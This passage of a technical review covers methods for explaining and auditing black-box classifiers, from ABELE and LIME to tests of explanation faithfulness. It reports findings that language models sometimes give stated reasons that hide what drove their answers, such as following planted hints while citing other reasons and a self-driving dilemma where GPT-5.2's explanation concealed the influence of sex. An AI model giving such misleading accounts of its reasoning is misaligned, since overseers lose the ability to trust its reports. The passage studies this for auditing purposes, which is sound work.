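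To explain one decision, ABELE encodes the picture as latent features and generates variations of them with the genetic algorithm from LORE. It decodes each variation, queries the classifier on the result, and fits a decision tree to the labels. The tree splits on latent features, which people can't interpret, so ABELE doesn't show the splits to the user. Instead it samples new latent points that satisfy the tree's rule for the original label, or a nearby rule for a different label, and decodes them into pictures. The user sees *exemplars*, which should get the same label as the original, and *counter-exemplars*, which should get a different one.

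For a picture of a 9, some exemplars looked very much like a 4 but still had a closed loop at the top. The classifier labelled a counter-exemplar with a gap in the loop as a 4. From this, a viewer can see roughly where the classifier's boundary between 9 and 4 lies, which a heat map of the original 9 would not show. ABELE also produces a map, but unlike RISE's, it marks what can vary without changing the label. The value for each pixel is the median difference between the original and the exemplars.

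ABELE's trees matched random forests better than LIME's linear models did on all three sets of pictures. For neural networks, LIME was slightly ahead on average, though its results varied more from picture to picture. ABELE's maps were much steadier under added noise. Its digit maps for a neural network scored 0.38, against 1.49 for LIME, where lower is better. Instead of testing the explanations on people, Guidotti and colleagues had a simple program label new pictures by finding the most similar example. With up to four examples, ABELE's generated pictures worked better than real ones chosen by two standard methods, but the advantage disappeared as the number of examples grew.

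ABELE's weakness is that its autoencoder loses detail when it compresses an image. Four numbers can describe the slant and thickness of a digit but not every stray mark. The rebuilt digits differed from the originals by about 44 brightness levels (root mean square), apparently out of 255. If an autoencoder for chest X-rays dropped the small marks that a portable scanner leaves, none of the generated pictures would vary them, so ABELE could not show that the classifier relies on them.

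### Classifiers that answer in text

Suppose the hospital replaces the alarm's formula with a language model that takes a patient's notes as input and outputs "alarm" or "silent". Some commercial interfaces return only this text, while others also return the log-probability of each token, so the investigator can use the log-probability of "alarm" as a score.

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the investigator can recover a score by asking the same question n times:

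estimated score = number of "alarm" answers ÷ n

standard error = √(score × (1 − score) ÷ n)

Suppose the model's chance of answering "alarm" equals the old formula's score. For a 50-year-old with low oxygen, that is 0.8 on the portable scanner and 0.5 on the fixed one. With 100 answers for each version of the notes, the difference of 0.3 has a standard error of 0.064, so the scanner's effect is clear. Smaller effects take far more answers to measure. On the fixed scanner, being over 70 raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.6, and measuring that difference to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 750 answers for each version. Sampling can also easily miss rare answers, just as random queries can miss rare behaviour.

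Running LIME with 1,000 altered copies and 100 answers for each would take 100,000 queries. This is wasteful because the linear fit already averages over the copies. One answer per copy gives the right coefficients on average, and if each part is present half the time, 1,000 answers give each coefficient a standard error of about 0.03 or less. Repeating queries is worthwhile only for the few inputs whose individual scores the investigator wants to report.

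The *temperature* setting, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, affects all these figures. At the lowest temperature, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so repeated queries yield only a label. The investigator should use the hospital's setting, or the scores will describe a different classifier.

### Which part of the prompt mattered

Language models often answer from documents that a search system has put in the prompt, and users want to know which sentences an answer rests on. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, try to find out in a few dozen queries. They measure how well a subset S of the sentences supports the original answer by

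V(S) = average log-probability of the answer's tokens, given the question and only the sentences in S

CAMAB assumes that V is approximately a constant plus a weight for each sentence present. It represents its estimate of each weight, and the uncertainty in that estimate, as a bell curve. In each round it draws a set of weights from these estimates, submits the sentences whose drawn weight is positive, and updates the estimates from the result. This is called a *bandit* method, after the gambler who must divide a budget between slot machines that seem to pay well and ones not yet tried. Sentences with uncertain weights still get tested because their drawn weights vary, while those that seem useless gradually drop out.

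The table shows results with Llama-3.1-8B and 40 queries per answer. Each figure is the fall in the answer's log-probability after removing the sentence the method ranked first, so higher is better. ContextCite is an earlier method that fits a sparse linear model to random subsets.

| Task | CAMAB | SHAP | ContextCite | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.429 | 0.024 |
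| TyDi QA (questions in many languages) | 0.596 | 0.596 | 0.429 | 0.069 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.358 | 0.073 |

CAMAB's advantage over SHAP is clear on only one of the three tasks. It is larger at 20 queries and mostly gone by 60. On 200 HotpotQA questions for which people had marked the supporting facts, CAMAB's first choice was one of those facts 78% of the time, compared with 68% for SHAP. This result measures agreement with people, not faithfulness.

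Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method, CAMAB, can settle on a poor solution. This seems likely when evidence is duplicated. If two sentences both report low oxygen, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, and repeatedly submitting them together reveals little about the effect of each. CAMAB also needs log-probabilities, and Pan and colleagues leave interfaces that return only text as an open problem.

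A single weight per sentence or word also hides combinations. Qin and colleagues measure these directly. Where v(T) is the score with only the words in T visible,

interaction of group S = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

For the alarm's oxygen and scanner, this is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, the coefficient of O × S in the formula. Calculating all the alarm's interactions recovers 0.4 for oxygen, 0.1 for age, 0.3 for oxygen and scanner together, and zero for everything else. But the calculation requires every masked copy, and a nine-word multiple-choice question with four one-word options has 8,192 of them.

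In practice, most interactions are close to zero. The strongest 3% to 5% were enough to reproduce a language model's scores with little error. SPEX and ProxySPEX, two methods for longer inputs, use this sparsity to avoid querying the model on every masked copy of the input. SPEX chooses its masks using patterns from error-correcting codes, while ProxySPEX fits boosted trees to the model's outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees.

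Interactions may not be stable enough to rely on. Qin and colleagues changed prompts in ways that should not matter, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers". When the model's answer changed, about half of the strong interactions reversed sign and at most 6.8% kept a similar strength. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of them shifted substantially. Some of this instability may come from how interactions are calculated. An interaction among four words combines 16 scores, so if each score moves independently by 0.1, the interaction typically moves by 0.4. Consistent with this, Qin and colleagues found that interactions among many words were the least stable. Whatever the cause, an explanation built from interactions applies to one wording of the prompt.

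Rezaee and colleagues designed their method, ESCI, for interfaces that return only text. They first collect the target model's responses to many prompts, using 20,000 queries. They then train a surrogate on these responses to give a low number, called an energy, to prompts and responses that belong together and a high one to mismatched pairs. A second, smaller network learns to pick the prompt sentences that best fit a chosen sentence of the response. After training, ESCI needs no further queries. A version of LIME adapted to text-only output takes 1,000 queries per prompt, so ESCI uses fewer queries in total after 20 prompts.

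The methods were tested on short biographies that two models wrote from lists of facts. The score is how well a biography sentence is preserved when the model is given only the selected facts, minus how well it is preserved when the model is given only the remaining facts. A separate model judged preservation by whether the new text implied the original sentence.

| Who or what selected the facts | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
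|---|---|---|
| LIME, text-only version | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.240 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| The model that wrote the biography | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.283 |

LIME scores higher than ESCI for both models, so ESCI's advantage is its lower cost. ESCI has to be trained for each specific model, and a hospital whose supplier updates the model every few months might have to pay for the 20,000 queries again. On this measure, ESCI beats the model's own explanation only for Llama, although Rezaee and colleagues write that it beats the models' self-explanations. For Gemma, the model's own selection scored highest.

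### Whether a model's stated reasons predict its answers

An operator can also ask the language model why it raised the alarm. The reply takes one query and is usually fluent, so it sounds plausible whether or not it is faithful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) test such replies by measuring their *simulatability*, or how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's output on new inputs.

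Their experiment covers 18 language models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. A model reads a description of a case, gives a yes/no answer and explains it. A second language model, the predictor, sees the case and the answer and predicts what the first model will say about a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The similar cases are real records that differ from the original in at most two features. Seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, supplied 1,000 pairs each, and five predictors judged every pair. The measure is

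normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%.

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The gain also varied greatly by topic, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. For some combinations of model and dataset, it was negative or indistinguishable from zero.

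Some explanations misled the predictors. For 5.8% to 15.1% of pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Such an explanation hides the influence of sex on the choice, which an auditor would want to find. In the income and breast cancer data, however, the misleading cases had more to do with ordinary features such as education than with sex or race.

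To test whether models' explanations contain self-knowledge that other models lack, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and for the GPT-5 family it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The explanations therefore seem to contain some self-knowledge, but another model's explanation provided around nine-tenths of the benefit. Evidently, the predictors mostly needed a good explanation of why a sensible reader would give that answer.

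Much of the contrary evidence comes from experiments that plant a hint in a question and check whether the model admits to using it. Models have often followed the hint but given other reasons. Mayne and colleagues object that newer models fall for planted hints less often, which leaves the test with fewer and fewer cases to measure. The results for biographies are mixed. Rezaee and colleagues also judged a sentence's survival by similarity of meaning instead of implication, using a sentence-embedding model. On that measure, the facts that Llama and Gemma selected as their own reasons scored below zero, meaning that the sentence survived better without them.

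These findings are compatible, because a stated reason can improve predictions on average and still be false in a particular case. If the language-model alarm gave low oxygen as its reason for sounding, a nurse would predict most of its answers better than before but would be wrong about many younger patients on the fixed scanner. The experiment also gave the models no incentive to hide anything, and its predictors were language models, so the gain for human readers could differ.

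### Language models as investigators

Language models can also investigate a black box by choosing queries and proposing a description. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, gave GPT-4o three kinds of black box: short programs that process lists, rules that generate strings of letters, and an equation for how a consumer values baskets of goods. With randomly chosen examples, GPT-4o's descriptions stopped improving after about ten, while a statistical method that weighed all the candidate rules against the data kept improving up to 100 examples.

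GPT-4o did better when it could choose its own queries after the first ten examples. In one case, the strings consisted of some As, the same number of Bs and twice as many Cs. GPT-4o found the pattern by submitting strings with unequal counts and learning which ones the rule excluded. Only part of the benefit came from the information these queries produced. A fresh copy of GPT-4o that received the same queries and answers as a finished list did worse than the copy that had chosen them, and Llama-3.3-70B gained less from GPT-4o's queries than from its own. Choosing a query apparently helped because it made the model commit to a hypothesis and test it. When it could not choose queries, GPT-4o invented over-complicated rules for the programs in 17 of 20 failures examined and overlooked evidence about the equation in 16 of 20.

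Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, reached a less favourable conclusion with a benchmark that first appeared in August 2025. It has 96 black boxes, including circuits, ciphers and game opponents, and scores models on predicting outputs for new inputs. OpenAI's o3 was the best of 19 models, with over 70% accuracy on most of the easy boxes and about 40% on most of the hard ones. The researchers also tested three models with all answers withheld until the last query had been submitted. Although the models could no longer adapt their queries to earlier answers, they did almost equally well on circuits and ciphers with or without this restriction.

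The two studies are compatible. Choosing queries can help even if the plan is fixed in advance, but a fixed plan will miss some behaviour. On one circuit, o4-mini switched on a single input at a time, in order, and then got every test case wrong. The same plan would miss the scanner's effect in the example alarm, because the scanner affects the score only when oxygen is low.

All these models are now obsolete, and their successors choose experiments better. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), where models must find the laws of invented physical worlds, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solved about half the worlds. Both did better with experiments they chose than with random ones, and Opus 4.7 kept improving as its budget grew. *DiG-bench* (August 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 beat 50 of 70 games whose rules it had to discover, while the weakest model tested beat one.

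Language models still fail harder tests more often than not. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on hidden-rule puzzles, and the best solved 24% of the private test levels. The closest match to auditing a classifier is *ChiProgramBench* (November 2026), a benchmark in which a model must rebuild an electronic circuit after experimenting on its pins. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded fully in 21 of 54 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 20, typically after about 50 probe calls and around five hours of work. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, succeeded in 7.

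GPT-6 Astra did much better at finding the planted flaws in Liu and Yang's audit, but the researchers had told it which inputs the audited models used and which kinds of flaw to look for. A hospital that uses a language model to investigate its alarm can usually name the inputs but not the kinds of flaw. The hospital can still test any rule the language model proposes on new, randomly drawn patients, and the confidence figures for that test don't depend on how the language model found the rule.

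## Testing whether an explanation is true of the classifier

The hospital can test a proposed rule on new patients, whatever produced the rule. An attribution or a heat map is harder to test, because the investigator has to supply the prediction that a query could contradict.

### Six checks in order

One explanation of the example alarm, from LIME's default software, is about the 75-year-old with low oxygen and a portable scan. It gives the scanner a weight of 0.07 and age a weight of 0.10. Another explanation, the surrogate "alarm if oxygen is low", is meant to describe the whole classifier.

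1. Write down what the explanation implies, for which inputs, and what result would contradict it. The weight of 0.07 could mean that portable scans raise the average score in the hospital by 0.07, which is nearly right. It could also mean that this patient would score 0.07 less on the fixed scanner, which is wrong. If nobody can name a contradicting result, there is nothing to test.
2. Query fresh inputs from the group the explanation is meant to cover. The sign of failure is a fall in agreement outside the fitting sample or within the group that matters. The surrogate agrees with the alarm on 94% of all patients, but ten new patients with low oxygen have a 97% chance of including at least one for whom it is wrong.
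3. Compare the result with a trivial guess. Among patients with low oxygen, "the alarm always sounds" is right 70% of the time. The surrogate makes the same prediction for all of them, so it has no skill in the only group where the alarm's label varies.
4. Repeat the explanation with new random draws. Rankings or signs that change between runs indicate too few samples. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, increased the number until the attributions stopped moving, which took 3,000 copies for LIME on two sets of personal records. Stability alone proves little, since DLIME was perfectly stable and often fitted badly.
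5. Vary the sampler or the baseline. The scanner's Shapley share was 0.09, 0.15 or 0.30 depending on the baseline, and in Burger's experiments LIME's own sampler changed the top-ranked feature for 90% of people. Any conclusion that depends on the choice has to state it.
6. Query the change the operator cares about. With the fixed scanner, the 75-year-old's score falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Anyone who used the weight of 0.07 to predict 0.83 now knows that it does not answer this question.

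The last check also works for a whole population. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a *spurious score* for a suspect feature. The investigator takes inputs that lack the feature and that the classifier does not put in a given class, adds the feature, and counts how many move into the class. For the alarm, the inputs are the patients on the fixed scanner who do not set it off, and switching them to the portable scanner sets it off for 13%. The figure is 100% if the investigator tests only those with low oxygen, so even a direct query can understate a problem if it averages over the wrong group.

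All six checks depend on an honest supplier or some independent evidence, because someone can build a classifier whose perturbation-based explanations make it look harmless.

### Removing features and watching the score

Researchers usually score explanations automatically, by removing features and recording what happens. For an explanation that names a few features, two common measures are

sufficiency = score of the full input − score with only the named features kept

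comprehensiveness = score of the full input − score with the named features removed

Low sufficiency is good, confusingly, because it means that the named features are enough to maintain the score. High comprehensiveness is good because it means that the score depends on them. For the 75-year-old, with "removed" meaning switched off:

| Features named | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
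|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen, over 70 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Low oxygen, portable scanner | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Over 70, portable scanner | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The explanation without oxygen does worst on both measures, but which of the other two does better depends on the measure. While oxygen is low, the scanner adds more to the score than age does, so keeping the scanner preserves more of the score. Once oxygen is removed, the scanner has no effect, so removing age as well lowers the score more than removing the scanner does.

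The deletion and insertion curves used to test RISE extend the same idea to a full ranking, and they have the same conflict. Deleting oxygen, then age, then the scanner takes the score from 0.9 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, an average of 0.325. Deleting the scanner second gives an average of 0.35, which is worse because lower is better for deletion. For insertion, where higher is better, the average is 0.525 with age second and 0.575 with the scanner second. A deletion test would therefore favour the ranking that puts the scanner last, which understates the alarm's flaw.

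A further measure, *infidelity*, tests whether attributions predict the size of a change:

infidelity = average of (sum of the removed features' attributions − actual fall in score)²

The Shapley shares against the all-off baseline were 0.55 for oxygen, 0.10 for age and 0.15 for the scanner. A second set of attributions, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3, gives the change in output when each feature is switched off alone. If the test removes one feature at a time, the second set has an infidelity of zero and the Shapley shares have 0.015. If the test uses every possible set of removals equally often, the Shapley shares do better, with an infidelity of 0.011 compared with 0.023 for the second set.

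In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can each reverse another's ranking of the same two explanations. They think the measures test different readings of an explanation, and that none of them has to be the true measure of faithfulness. In their view, a list of features can mean "the output depends on these" or "these are enough", and attributions can be forecasts of change or only a ranking, so whoever uses the explanation has to choose a reading before choosing a measure. That seems right, and it is why the first check comes first. For example, an operator who wants to know what the other scanner would have done needs a test that changes only the scanner.

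All these measures are flawed because removing features can create inputs that never occur. In the hospital that gives portable scans only to patients with low oxygen, two scoring formulas agreed on every real patient. Removing low oxygen from the 75-year-old's record produces a patient with normal oxygen and a portable scan, which the hospital never sees. The score falls by 0.7 under the formula with 0.3 (O × S) but only by 0.4 under the one with 0.3 S, so the same explanation gets two different marks for comprehensiveness. One remedy, ROAR, retrains the model without the removed features, but Krishna and colleagues point out that people often need explanations for models they cannot access, let alone retrain.

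### Tests with a known answer

If researchers know what a classifier responds to, they can check an explanation against that knowledge. The example alarm is a synthetic classifier of this kind. Researchers don't know in advance what a real network responds to, so they plant a feature during training and check that the network has learned to use it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network on images in which every bird was pasted onto sky and every dog onto bamboo forest. The network classified empty sky and bamboo scenes with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. They compared maps from 15 explanation methods with an ideal map that marked only the background, using a visual similarity score on which 1 means identical. LIME scored 0.59 and Kernel SHAP 0.58, while random maps scored almost zero. Two other methods scored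 below 0.08 against this map, but 0.89 and 0.98 against a more lenient one. The researchers built the lenient map partly from each method's own output for the empty background, so a high score against it is weaker evidence that the explanation is true of the classifier.

The same methods were of little use for finding mislabelled training pictures. When the researchers flipped 10% of the labels, the maps for the affected pictures looked much like the maps made with correct labels, with similarities from 0.73 to 0.99.

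A fair test checks that the method marks a planted feature when the network relies on it and leaves it unmarked when the network ignores it. In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues added a hospital tag to one class of training images and compared networks that relied on the tag with networks that did not. The table shows how closely each method's map of a tagged image resembled a map of the tag alone. All four methods use the network's gradients, so the figures don't apply directly to query-based methods.

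| Method | Hand X-rays: network uses tag | Hand X-rays: network ignores tag | Dog photographs: network uses tag | Dog photographs: network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On dog photographs, the gradient maps highlighted the tag slightly more when the network ignored it than when the network used it. A tester who looked only at networks that used the tag would have called all four methods successful.

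The researchers conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals a spurious feature that the user doesn't already suspect, and that a blurred background is hard to detect even for someone looking for it. On images without the tag, the maps from the two kinds of network differed, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods, but this would help only someone who had a sound network for comparison. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that some methods may detect unknown spurious features.

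Another approach is to damage the classifier and check whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the training set, although they could only guess on new images. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation barely responded to the random weights, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using any classifier. Integrated Gradients maps still looked like the original object, but their pattern of positive and negative values had changed.

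Test results depend partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. A method that outlines whatever is in the picture can look insensitive when there is only one thing to outline. Because changing the task changed the result, a pass or failure should be reported with the task.

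An investigator who can only query the classifier, and so can't randomise its weights, can instead shuffle its recorded outputs among the queries and fit the explanation again. If the new explanation still looks meaningful, then looking meaningful is not evidence that an explanation is true of the classifier.

### When explainers disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods conflict. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs, but rarely about the exact numbers. The researchers turned these concerns into six measures, such as the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common.

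For the 75-year-old, LIME's default software ranks the features in the order oxygen, age, scanner, while the Shapley shares against the all-off baseline rank them oxygen, scanner, age. The two explanations share one of their top two features, give one of the three features the same rank, and agree on every sign. Only the second explanation gives an operator much reason to think about the scanner.

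The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. On a network trained to predict COMPAS risk groups from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for several defendants. On a news classifier, most pairs placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words at the same rank. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which ranked patches, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which ranked single pixels. How much the methods disagree evidently depends on the units they rank as well as on the methods themselves.

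In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations. When they chose one over the other, their most common reasons were the method's theory or publication date (33%), agreement with intuition (32%) and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Asked about their own work, 14 said they had met such conflicts. Seven of these relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflicts, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The finding that 86% of practitioners lack a principled method is therefore based on 12 of these 14 people. Choosing by intuition is the worst of these habits because it favours explanations that seem plausible, whether or not they are true of the classifier.

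Later work helps explain why the methods conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods explain the same output with the same units, baseline and perturbations. Otherwise they calculate different quantities, which there is no reason to expect to match. *GRANITE* (2026) traces conflicts to how methods fill in missing features and handle interactions, then looks for regions of the input space where the explanations agree. Splitting the alarm's patients by oxygen produces such regions. Among patients with low oxygen, the score is 0.5 + 0.1 A + 0.3 S, a plain weighted sum, so both LIME and SHAP rank the scanner above age.

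Developers can also train a classifier so that explainers disagree less about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does this by making agreement one of the goals of training. This doesn't help with an existing black box, and agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is true, since two methods that query the same unrealistic inputs can make the same mistake.

Explanations can also differ between models that make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of such models across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, the models' top three features differed by at least one, and in 8.0% they had none in common. Both explanations can be correct. For example, sex might be among the top three features for a logistic model but not for boosted trees, so an audit's result would depend on which model the company deployed.

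### Consistency across equally accurate models

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) uses metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique for programs whose correct output nobody knows. The tester states how outputs should relate to one another and looks for violations. In this paper, the relations connect a model's attributions to its responses when a feature changes.

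The researchers trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best model's, a collection known as a Rashomon set. This left 16 models of Californian house prices and 27 of wine quality. They tested SHAP and LIME on 50 inputs per dataset. Each figure below is a violation rate. The rows that compare two models count only the pairs to which the relation applies.

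| Expected relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top-ranked feature moves the output more than changing the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, changing it moves both outputs the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few pairs |
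| Features with almost no attribution have almost no effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The top two features' effects are in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The attributions were far better than random ones at ranking features by their effect. They were much less reliable as measures of the size of each effect, and roughly three in ten of the features they marked as unimportant still mattered. This last error is the most worrying for an operator, who may ignore a feature because its attribution is small.

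An explanation can fail a test without containing an error. The alarm's exact Shapley shares for oxygen and the scanner have a ratio of 3.7, while the effects of switching them off separately have a ratio of 2.3. SHAP would therefore fail the proportionality test even if it calculated those shares exactly.

In the third row, when SHAP named different top features for two models, the models' sensitivities matched that difference about as rarely as they did with random attributions. Spieker and colleagues suspect that such differences often come from the explainer. LIME named the same top feature for nearly every wine model, but the experiment doesn't settle whether one feature dominates or LIME fails to show differences between the models. All the models were tree-based and predicted amounts, so the rates may not carry over to classifiers or to other kinds of model.

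### One trust score or several results

A hospital manager might prefer a single number. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, propose a Trust Score, by default the plain average of two parts. Robustness is the stability of the attributions when small random changes are made to the input. Fidelity is supposed to be high when the top-ranked features matter to the classifier, and its formula is

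fidelity = 1 − |score − score with the top features set to their averages| ÷ |score|

This formula does the reverse of what its designers intend, because it equals 1 when replacing the top features changes nothing. For the 75-year-old in the alarm example, an explanation that names only oxygen scores 0.38, and one that names only age scores 0.93.

The error affects the published results, which come from models of malnutrition in Madagascar. For a neural network, replacing LIME's top three features changed the output by 1.6% on average, compared with 16% for SHAP's top three. LIME nevertheless got the higher Trust Score, 0.812 to SHAP's 0.729. For a set of boosted trees, SHAP sometimes returned zero for every feature. Its robustness score on those trees was 0.978, because an explanation that is all zeros hardly changes.

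Even with a corrected formula, averaging would give half the maximum score to an explanation that is always the same and always wrong. Readers couldn't distinguish it from one that is moderately consistent and moderately accurate. Ralinirina and colleagues accept that their score loses nuance and that its weights need expert judgement. A single score may help sort many models by how soon they need attention, but someone deciding whether to rely on an explanation needs the separate results, each with its inputs and its trivial guess.

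Reporting results separately also makes people less likely to treat one property as a sign of another. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, added a penalty against stereotyping to the training of a classifier for human rights cases. The sufficiency of its SHAP explanations worsened in all five training runs, while its accuracy and its treatment of different groups did not change. An auditor would have been wrong to take the worse explanations as a warning about fairness. The researchers advise measuring fairness directly.

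### From the explanation to the classifier to the world

People who rely on an explanation often infer three things at once: how the classifier behaves, what mechanism inside it produces that behaviour, and what is true of the world. The checks above test only the inference about behaviour, and only for the kinds of input the investigator sampled.

Classifiers that work differently inside can give the same output for every input. The alarm could calculate its score with its formula or look it up among eight stored scores, and no query would distinguish the two. An operator seldom needs to know which method it uses, but an engineer who plans to modify the software does, and has to inspect the code to find out.

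Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that an explanation of a model doesn't justify conclusions about the world, even when the model predicts perfectly and the explanation is perfectly faithful. Scientists and doctors are tempted to draw such conclusions. Reliability is how well the model's predictions match real outcomes, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. Neither measures how the real outcomes come about, so the two together can't establish it. Oh and Jin work through three cases, each harder to detect than the one before.

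In one case, networks that read chest X-rays relied partly on the letters that mark the left and right sides of the image. An explanation correctly listed these letters, in the same form as cloudy areas of the lung. It didn't show that the cloudy areas were medical features while the letters only reflected where the images came from. Ordinary testing exposed the problem, because the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

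Suppose the misleading feature is how patients lie for the scan, and that it matches the diagnosis in every population anyone can test. A model that relies on posture and a model that relies on signs of the disease then make identical predictions on all the available data, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Because no sick patient in the data lies as healthy patients do, someone has to alter an image deliberately or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Either step requires knowledge about the disease or the hospital that the model doesn't supply.

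In the last case, which involves no misleading feature, two models agree with reality on every possible input, but only one works internally as reality does. Both are perfectly reliable and can have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist with the wrong model has the same evidence as a scientist with the right one, so that evidence can't justify a belief about the real mechanism. According to Oh and Jin, building causal assumptions into the model doesn't solve this problem, because the assumptions are themselves claims about the world that somebody brought in from outside.

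This last case is less of a problem for practical questions. A model that was right about every input, including patients whose condition someone had deliberately changed, would correctly predict what a treatment does, whatever its internal workings. But nobody could know that the model was right about those patients without treating some of them, and Oh and Jin say such outside evidence is needed. They allow that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis worth testing if other knowledge supports it.

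## What explanations change in operators' judgement

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still leave its reader no better at their job. Studies of how people use explanations measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse:

- satisfaction, or whether people like the explanation and find it clear
- trust, or how willing they are to rely on the classifier
- simulatability, or how well they predict the classifier
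- decision quality, or how often their own final decision is right

Suppose the example alarm's screen shows "low oxygen" whenever the alarm sounds. Nurses would probably like this explanation because it makes medical sense, and they might trust the alarm more. They could also use the rule it suggests to predict the alarm correctly for most patients. But they might start to treat silence as a sign of normal oxygen and miss the low-oxygen patients for whom the alarm stays silent. In that case, the first three outcomes would improve, but decisions would get worse.

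### The husky and the wolf

The early evidence was hopeful. Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME's developers, deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The only two errors were a husky in snow labelled as a wolf and a wolf without snow labelled as a husky. Ten students said they trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

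This was a success for explanation by sampling, but no comparison group took a second look without explanations. The researchers had also chosen a flaw that anyone could recognise once it was highlighted, and the students' only task was to judge the classifier.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used huskies and wolves again in a larger experiment. Their 1,150 online participants studied a classifier's outputs, with or without heat maps, and then predicted its output on new pictures. Most of the maps came from the network's internals, though one method covered patches of the picture and queried the network. Maps helped people predict the outputs of the husky classifier and of another that identified leaves, but none helped with a set of difficult everyday photographs. A method's score on automatic faithfulness tests poorly predicted how much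 it helped people.

### Predicting the classifier

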